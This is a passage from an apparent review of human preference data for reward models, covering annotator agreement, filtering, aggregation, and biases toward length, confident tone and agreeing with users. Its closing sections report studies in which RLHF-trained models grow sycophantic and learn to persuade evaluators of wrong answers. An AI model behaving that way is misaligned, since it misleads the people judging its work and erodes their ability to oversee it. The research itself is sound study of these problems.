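| *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness; safety; overall preference | Crowdworkers | Agreement 69.00%; 66.53%; 61.65% | Before |
| *RMB* | Helpfulness; harmlessness | Students | Agreement 70%; 86% | Before |
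| *HREF* | Following instructions | Native English speakers with degrees | Agreement 67.0% | Before |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref comparisons | Experts and crowdworkers | Weighted kappa 0.268 | Before |
| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2, preferences from rating differences | US annotators | Weighted kappa 0.389 | Before |
| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | US annotators | Weighted kappa 0.465; 0.706; 0.791 | Before; after changes and filtering; after a further filter |
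| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer2-Preference, direct comparisons | Scale AI annotators | Weighted kappa 0.489; 0.843; 0.878 | Before; after removing outliers and wide spreads; after removing ties too |
| Wang and colleagues | HelpSteer3-Preference comparisons | Annotators in 77 countries and regions, many of them specialists | Weighted kappa 0.890 | After |
| *TaP* | Responses from two models | Human annotators | Agreement near 80% | Before |
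| *GDPval* | Professional work | Experts in the occupation | Agreement 71% | Before |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | Experts with at least a master's degree | Agreement 71.4%; Fleiss' kappa 0.428 | Before |
| *SocialArena* | Four-way preference label | Three annotators per item | All three agree 39.18% | Before |

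### How filtering raises the figure

The three agreement figures for HelpSteer2-Preference come from a single round of annotation, with nothing judged again. Agreement was 0.489 before filtering. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgements and cases where the judgements differed by more than 2 points, and to 0.878 after they also dropped ties.

Discarding labels that disagree raises measured agreement, even when the labels are worthless. Suppose that five people toss coins to choose between the responses in each pair, and the developer keeps the three judgements that match best. At least three of the five tosses always match, so the remaining labels show 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, even though the developer has not dropped any pairs.

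NVIDIA's scale has six points, so the effect is less extreme. If three people each pick a score at random from −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, there are 216 possible triples. In 60 of them, the scores lie within 2 points of each other. Six of those mix −1 and 1 and so round to a tie, and the other 54 have all three scores on the same side of zero. The table compares the weighted kappa of these random triples with the published values.

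| Stage | HelpSteer2-Preference | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 0.489 | 0 |
| After dropping wide spreads | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| After dropping ties too | 0.878 | 0.86 |
| Pairs kept at the end | about 70% | 25% |

The calculation for random scores measures distance as the difference between two scores. Counting steps on the scale, which has no zero, gives random figures of 0.76 and 0.77 instead. With either measure, filtering makes guesses look like strong agreement. NVIDIA's annotators were plainly not guessing, but the evidence is the 0.489 and the much larger share of their pairs that survived filtering, rather than the 0.878.

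The share of surviving pairs is a fair guide to agreement only when each pair has three judgements. With five, at least three people must favour the same response. Their scores can't differ by more than 2 points, so the rule against widely spread scores never removes a pair.

The rise in agreement on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, from a kappa of 0.465 to 0.706, is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues made several changes at once. They clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, which may have made annotators judge more alike. They also added two annotators when the first three disagreed widely, kept the three ratings closest to each other, and removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with their colleagues. A final filter removed widely spread ratings and raised kappa to 0.791. By the end, NVIDIA and its vendor had excluded about half of all annotations.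 The published figures do not separate the effect of better judgement from the effect of these exclusions.

The published kappas therefore can't be used to rank these datasets by how consistent their annotators were. HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 was calculated after heavy filtering and MultiPref's 0.268 before any, so HelpSteer3-Preference may or may not have had the more consistent annotators. Even NVIDIA's own comparison is uncertain. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference beside a count of 9,125 samples, which includes ties, but the 2024 paper gives 0.878 only for the 7,118 pairs left after removing ties. HelpSteer2's unfiltered figures, 0.389 and 0.489, come from the same project and differ partly because one uses ratings and the other direct comparisons.

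Filtering labels can raise agreement without improving the training data. Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter labels generally made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the annotators with the lowest agreement did not help.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement tells a developer how often two people match, but the developer usually wants to know how often one person is right. Under strong assumptions, one follows from the other. Suppose that every pair has a better response, that each annotator identifies it with probability a, and that annotators make their mistakes independently. Two annotators match if both are right, which has probability a², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)², since with two options there is only one way to be wrong:

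agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% gives an accuracy of about 84%, and 63% gives about 75%. An annotator who errs one time in six disagrees with an equally good colleague more than one time in four, because either of them may be wrong. Annotator errors also limit a reward model's measured accuracy. If annotators are right 84% of the time, a model that always identified the better response would match only 84% of their labels. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched 72.4% of labels from the annotators who had supplied the models' training data.

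Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough test. Single annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time and with the researchers 72% of the time, which implies that both groups were 83% accurate. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three annotators would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time, compared with the 77% observed.

That is encouraging, but the assumptions fail in several ways. Annotators may differ in skill. If two people have accuracies a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so a and b can't both be worked out from one agreement rate. The 63% agreement in Bai and colleagues' study implies 75% accuracy only if researchers and crowdworkers were equally accurate. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers were right 66% of the time.

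Pairs also differ in difficulty. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, but 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Such variation makes the formula overestimate accuracy. Suppose that annotators are always right on 46% of pairs and can only guess on the other 54%. They agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which makes 73%. Their average accuracy is also 73%, but the formula gives 84%. When only difficulty varies and nobody does worse than guessing, 73% agreement is consistent with any average accuracy from 73% to 84%.

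Mistakes that annotators share distort the accuracy estimate more, because two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing. If every annotator wrongly prefers a confident but false answer on 10% of pairs, and mistakes on the rest are independent, then 73% agreement corresponds to an overall accuracy of about 0.73. Annotators' judgements also stop being independent when they discuss them. Researchers who had talked comparisons over agreed 95% of the time, which the formula would convert to an accuracy of 0.97, but they may have corrected each other's mistakes or simply given way.

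The formula also applies only if there is a right answer. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), reward models usually rest on a different assumption, that a label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. If 84% of people prefer one poem and 16% prefer another, two people chosen at random agree 73% of the time. They would agree just as often if everyone had the same taste but made mistakes on 16% of pairs. An agreement rate therefore can't show whether people are making mistakes or have different preferences.

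## Why do annotators disagree, with each other and with themselves?

Asking the same person twice can separate mistakes from differences of taste. In the example of the two poems, if the 16% really like the second poem better, everyone will make the same choice when they see the pair again. If everyone has the same taste but slips on 16% of judgements, each person will match their own earlier answer only 73% of the time. More generally, if each annotator has a fixed probability p of choosing response A and answers independently each time, then:

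average self-agreement − average agreement between two people = 2 × variance of p across people

In the poem example, if tastes differ, p is 1 for 84% of people and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.134 and the gap is 27 percentage points. If everybody shares one taste, the gap is zero.

Some annotators may also have no settled preference and choose only because they have to give an answer. Like careless annotators with firm views, they will often contradict themselves, so repeating the question isn't enough to tell the two groups apart. Asking annotators to look again can help, because those who misread a response will usually correct their choice, while those with no preference have no earlier view to return to. Annotators can also be consistently wrong. Someone who believes that England won Euro 2024 will choose the wrong answer every time, and only checking the facts will show that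 this is an error rather than a matter of taste.

| Explanation | Same pair again | Same content in new words | After a careful second look | Link to the person's background or other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Choice often changes | Choice may change | People converge on one answer | Little or none |
| Different tastes or values | Choice stays the same | Choice stays the same | People still differ | Yes |
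| No settled preference | Choice often changes | Choice may follow the wording | People may still waver | Weak |

Few preference datasets include the repeated items needed to measure how often annotators agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated comparisons and matched their own earlier choices about as often as, or less often than, two different people match each other in other studies. If that held generally, differences of taste would explain little of the disagreement between annotators, but ten people and one kind of task are not enough to generalise from.

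### Tastes, interpretations and mistakes

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs that annotators disagreed on in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. These "diverging" pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. When the researchers required a strong preference on each side, the shares fell to 11% in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check how consistently they could apply the list. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

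| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other imitates the server's prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
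| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for someone who has just heard the term | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Whether to suggest acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
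| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the assumption behind a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A response that recommends the wrong algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Matters of style, above all length, appear far more often than errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of it. The table is better evidence of what contested pairs look like than of what the annotators were thinking, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text. If one response is long and the other short, people may disagree because they like different lengths, or because one of them skimmed the long response and missed its best point. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the full set of causes for a pair (kappa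 just under 0.6).

Linking judgements to the people who made them gives more direct evidence of lasting differences. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked the same 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers had a language model write each request at 11 levels of harm, then chose mostly borderline versions. Participants disagreed, for example, about how harmful it was to ask which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

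Annotators who had more experience of online abuse or used social media more gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Random carelessness would not produce these patterns. But the effects are small. Personal traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variance comes from differences between the prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. A higher average can also reflect how someone uses the scale rather than stricter values.

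### Answers without a settled preference

Survey researchers met this problem long before language models existed. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often weakly correlated. Many people seemed to have no opinion but to answer anyway, and such an answer is called a non-attitude. A constructed preference is a milder case, in which a person works out an answer on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Psychologists have found that people may choose A over B but rate B higher, and that describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different decisions.

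A constructed preference still carries some information. An annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on it. They argue that developers should find out which kind of answer they have before deciding how to combine different people's answers.

Their evidence comes from PluriHarms and from PRISM, which has records of people returning to the same or similar text. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Many conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which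 participants could not see. Kirk and colleagues wanted personal views, so they gave no guidelines on what makes a good reply. They acknowledged that rating on such a scale is more demanding than ranking and adds noise to each person's answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar items that the same annotator had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

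These figures do not measure inconsistency alone. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and the same response, so participants may have had good reasons for many of the differences in the other pairs. A robustness check in the paper's appendix, using the same similarity threshold, gives a rate of 54.9% among 43,933 pairs, and the paper does not clearly explain why the totals differ so much. The larger set may include different replies to one opening message, since a participant who rates four replies creates six pairs with the same prompt.

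In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies were cases where an annotator gave that prompt a clearly higher rating, as the researchers expected.

The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that the two prompts in each made the same request. In 16.7% of these cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the version about "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms at 100, and the version about "boron levels" and suppressing automatic shutdown at 0. The average rating also fell, from 80 to 65. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were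 equivalent, and some annotators may have thought the first version sounded more like sabotage. Almost nobody changed their rating much on the most innocuous pair, which asked where Goldman Sachs executives had studied.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in the PRISM data in which one person had given different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted the cases into four categories.

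| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting and an offer of help in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

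The table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency and left out identical replies that people had scored alike. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they could see no basis for a preference, but a careless movement of the slider could have produced the same scores. In PRISM, participants rated two replies from the same model side by side after the opening turn, so some of the 44 cases may be identical replies scored differently on one screen, which wouldn't show a change of mind over time.

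Both datasets contain ratings, which can change even when an annotator's preference between two responses does not. Someone who rates two responses at 80 and 60 one day, then 60 and 40 the next, has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the same response. In PluriHarms, annotators rated requests to a model and never saw responses. The results therefore show that individual scores are unstable, but not how often annotators would reverse a comparison.

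### The effect of removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistent annotators change the overall harm rating. For each annotator in PluriHarms, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme, such as child harm, by the variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings. Annotators with below-median ratios, whom the researchers treated as more consistent, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others. If the ratio measures consistency, inconsistent annotators give lower harm ratings on average, and collecting more labels won't cancel their effect.

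To see how this would affect labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, their appendix lists 17 flipped prompts (11.3% of 150) when only the more consistent annotators voted, and another 11 when only the less consistent ones did. Together these make 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine the two.

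The ratio is also an uncertain measure of consistency because it compares ratings of different prompts. An annotator who gives 95 to everything involving children gets a lower ratio than one who separates mild requests from serious ones. This could at least partly explain why the supposedly consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. Without an independent standard of harm, we also can't tell from the flipped verdicts whether either group was right.

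Existing statistical models can give each annotator a separate error rate, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer model of noise is not enough because different causes need different remedies: a developer should discard a non-attitude, rewrite a confusing question and keep a real difference of values. To the objection that people were simply not paying attention, they reply that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and that it varied with the content. But people can pass an attention check and still put little thought into scoring a reply to "Hello".

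Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating only 5 to 8% of each annotator's work. In their example, 500 repeated judgements add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They expect human preferences to remain important in safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even as developers train models on answers that a program can check. They concede that nobody yet knows how common the problem is across the datasets developers use, or whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

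### What averaging does when people want different things

Most reward models receive the prompt and the responses but no information about the annotator. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". It can be the annotator's identity, a passing mood or the instructions they followed. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that annotators prefer a response to the alternatives.

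Suppose three groups of drivers judge three answers to a question about changing a tyre. The hypothetical scores, from 0 to 10, show how useful each group finds each answer.

| | Share of annotators | Short checklist | Medium answer | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced drivers | 40% | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Beginners | 35% | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Occasional drivers | 25% | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Annotators who like it best | | 40% | 25% | 35% |
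| Average usefulness | | 5.75 | 5.90 | 7.40 |
| Borda count | | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.350 |
| Bradley-Terry score | | 0.07 | 0.35 | −0.41 |

The medium answer beats the checklist with 60% of the votes and the full instructions with 65%, so its Borda count, the average of the two, is 0.625. This is the highest score, although only a quarter of annotators like the medium answer best. The full instructions get the lowest score, although they are the most useful on average. Beginners get almost nothing from the other two answers, but a comparison records only which answer they prefer, so their strong preference for the full instructions counts no more than an experienced driver's mild preference for the checklist.

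The result follows from the loss function. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which requires

Σ logistic(r(A) − r(B)) = Σ (share of annotators who prefer A to B)

where both sums run over every alternative B. The fitted scores must therefore reproduce each response's total share of wins. For the medium answer, the probabilities implied by the scores are 0.57 and 0.68, which add up to 1.25, as do the observed shares of 0.60 and 0.65. The left side rises with r(A), so a response with more wins in total needs a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

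Random slips do less harm than differences between groups in this idealised setting. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the model still ranks responses by their average usefulness if the variation in people's judgements is independent between responses and has the same distribution for each. But they prove that no method using only comparisons can recover that ranking in every case. In the tyre example, the full instructions could become ten times as useful to beginners without changing any choice. The researchers do not claim that averaging usefulness is always better, since a small group with extreme preferences could then dominate the result.

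Annotators without preferences can change which answer wins, depending on how they choose. If half of all annotators chose at random, every Borda count would move halfway towards 0.5 and the order would stay the same. If that half always picked the shortest answer to finish sooner, the checklist, which is the shortest, would win with a count of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for the medium answer.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as is well known for Borda voting. If three-quarters of the experienced drivers claimed to prefer the full instructions to the medium answer, the medium answer's count would fall to 0.475 and the full instructions' count would rise to 0.500. The checklist, which is the experienced drivers' real favourite, would then win with 0.525.

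### Reward models that predict a range of opinions

A single score for each response also cannot distinguish indifference from conflict. The ideal score gap between two responses is zero both when everyone finds them equally good and when half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

In practice, the gap between the two responses' scores is often far from zero on contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 other pairs from each dataset. A model trained to predict average ratings in HelpSteer2 gave an average gap of 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 on contested pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34. The researchers describe the model's scores as similarly decisive for agreed and contested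 pairs, though the gap for contested pairs is about halfway between those for agreed pairs and ties. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label did not solve the problem.

Distributional reward models predict a range of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and training adjusts both to match the spread of annotators' answers. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of less than 0.5 between two responses' scores as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If the average is still zero but the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call a tie, 23% will strongly prefer one response and 23% will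 strongly prefer the other.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to test whether a model could detect conflict. Here, AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a smaller gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of conflict.

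| Reward model | MultiPref: matches annotators' choices | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: matches annotators' choices | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

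The best distributional models had an AUROC about 0.16 higher than ordinary Bradley-Terry models. On MultiPref, the version with a mean and standard deviation achieved this gain without predicting choices less accurately. An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest, because the model puts the two pairs in the wrong order about 35% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier used a distributional model to deal with conflicting instructions. In Anthropic's public dataset, some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but an ordinary reward model was trained without information about which criterion applied. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful. The harmful response had been produced by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The ordinary model trained on both kinds of label scored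 the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases. A distributional model did so in 13.4% when the researchers ranked responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted scores, a very pessimistic estimate. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement depended on this ranking method, since the same model's average scores favoured the harmful response in 32.1% of cases.

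Language models used as judges may not reflect disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref pairs on which people's preferences diverged, and in 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. They also used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge. In 21 of them, models disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always favoured compliance. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge ruled against that model in five.

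## When annotators agree, are they right?

Agreement measures reliability, which is how consistent a judgement is when someone repeats it. Developers also need validity, meaning that the judgement is right, or at least captures what the label is supposed to record. Labels can be perfectly reliable without being valid. If every annotator always picks the longer of two answers, they agree 100% of the time but are wrong whenever the shorter answer is better.

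When several people judge the same pair, their random errors partly cancel out, but an error they all make does not. If a confidently stated falsehood misleads every annotator on one pair in ten, they will agree on all of those pairs, and the majority label can be right at most 90% of the time, however many annotators there are.

Collecting more labels of the same kind won't expose a mistake that annotators share. Researchers need an outside check, such as questions with known answers, responses altered in only one respect, or a statistical analysis of which features predict people's choices.

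### Length and formatting

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found in experiments on three datasets that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making responses longer. This doesn't establish whether people like length itself or something that often comes with it, such as detail or headings.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separated the effect of length from the effects of other features in seven datasets. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one response's numbers from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that had to describe each difference using about four features from a list of 32. A language model read pairs in which a feature was prominent and described how the two responses differed. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed a response's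 chance of being preferred when both responses had the same number of words.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
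| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. The features accounted for about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. These results are correlational, so a feature may predict choices without causing them.

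Formatting mattered even with length held constant. In Community Alignment, responses written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a 48-point disadvantage, although an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Whether this is an error depends on what the developer asked for. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference ranked good formatting below following instructions and being correct. A preference for formatting becomes a bias when it outweighs a factual mistake. Movva and colleagues could not test for that because they had removed questions with objectively correct answers.

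A reward model can also learn a bad rule from good labels. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the 34-point penalty on sustainability. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the topic was irrelevant to those prompts. The annotators were probably right to mark those responses down, but a reward model trained on their choices could penalise responses that discuss sustainability even when a user asks about it.

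The dislike of refusals on LMArena is more serious, because many of the losing responses had correctly refused toxic requests and the winners had often complied. A reward model trained on the original labels chose the right response in 8.9% of the safety items in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 examples in which the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy on the safety items rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other subjects. Their method can find a shared preference, but somebody still has to decide whether that preference is wrong.

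Long responses may create another bias, because an annotator in a hurry may judge mostly by the opening lines. A recorded comparison doesn't show how much of each response the annotator read. A developer could test for this bias by attaching different openings to the same text and checking whether annotators' choices change.

### Confidence

Annotators can miss mistakes in a response that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated responses that varied in assertiveness and asked people to mark the errors in them. Assertiveness affected how people judged errors, and annotators preferred the more assertive responses. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

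The experiment varied tone deliberately, so its result is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation in an existing dataset. The result also suggests that a developer can't avoid the problem by asking annotators to mark errors instead of stating preferences.

The table above shows that annotators' preference for confidence varies between datasets. Annotators in HH-RLHF marked down uncertainty, but those in PRISM, who often discussed religion or abortion, marked down definitive opinions. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even though the annotators may only have wanted an answer where one was possible. NVIDIA told its annotators to prefer the response that admitted uncertainty when a question had no definite answer.

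### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in the helpfulness comparisons of HH-RLHF. They used 23 features of each pair of responses to predict which one the annotators chose. The predictions were right for 71.3% of pairs held back for testing, about the same as for a reward model with 52 billion parameters. With the other features held equal, annotators tended to choose the response that matched the user's beliefs.

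But users are often right, and then a good response should agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta therefore had a language model judge both how much each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim was sound. The model's judgements of inappropriate agreement had matched people's on about 92% of test items. The researchers then calculated how often the preferred response was the more validating one, minus how often it was the less validating one.

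| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both responses validated the user equally. The overall preference for agreement is modest, and some of it is justified. The 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena are worrying, though, because people there favoured the validating response when the user's moral claim was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the choice of annotators and the instructions they receive affect the result. They recommend more representative annotators and a better balance of valid and invalid claims in the data, but the effects of these changes have not been measured.

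Human comparisons may also be a smaller cause of sycophancy than researchers once assumed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open model families at successive stages of training. The models were already substantially sycophantic after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers. Preference training changed this little or not at all on most benchmarks. The four most sycophantic datasets for each model came from supervised fine-tuning. If this holds for other models, cleaning the comparisons alone won't eliminate sycophancy. Context can also make a trained model more sycophantic. In the Meta experiments, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

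### What annotators give as their reasons

The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference rarely mentioned tone when they explained their choices. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify what the annotators discussed in one written justification for each of 6,618 pairs.

| Topic | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Length or level of detail | 23.6% |
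| Style, such as being friendly, engaging or persuasive | 5.9% |
| Agreement with the user or imitation of their writing | 1.4% |

The 5.9% figure for style covers only tone. Another 13.5% of justifications mentioned how well structured a response was, which Wang and colleagues grouped with coherence, so presentation mattered more often than the style figure suggests.

Wang and colleagues take the low figures for style and agreement as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But the annotators may just as easily have learned which reasons the guidelines accept. Someone won over by a confident tone may sincerely write that the response was more accurate, and the assertiveness experiment gives reason to expect this. To distinguish between the two explanations, a developer could give the guidelines to only one of two groups of annotators, then check whether the groups'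 choices differ as well as their reasons.

The reasons annotators give carry some information. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment with four features their method had found in each pair of responses. At least one of the four matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from those absent from the pair. So people often name a real difference between the responses, but it may not be what decided their choice.

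The NVIDIA team also tried training on the justifications. A model trained to write a reason along with its choice scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained only to name the better response scored 90.0.

Annotators who break the rule against using a chatbot can copy its reasons as well as its choices. This cheating is hard to detect in the data because it can raise agreement. Suppose annotators are right 84% of the time and err independently, so they agree on 73% of pairs. If half of them start copying the choices of the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, agreement rises to 75% while average accuracy falls to 77%. A developer who dropped the annotators with the lowest agreement would tend to keep those who cheat.

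### Tasks that annotators cannot check

Training may make these errors worse, because a model rewarded for convincing people could get better at convincing them when it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

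Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take an ordinary reader around 15 minutes. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators saw responses from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

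The researchers used two reward models for the passages, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. They had noticed that people checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong responses accepted, before → after RLHF |
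|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

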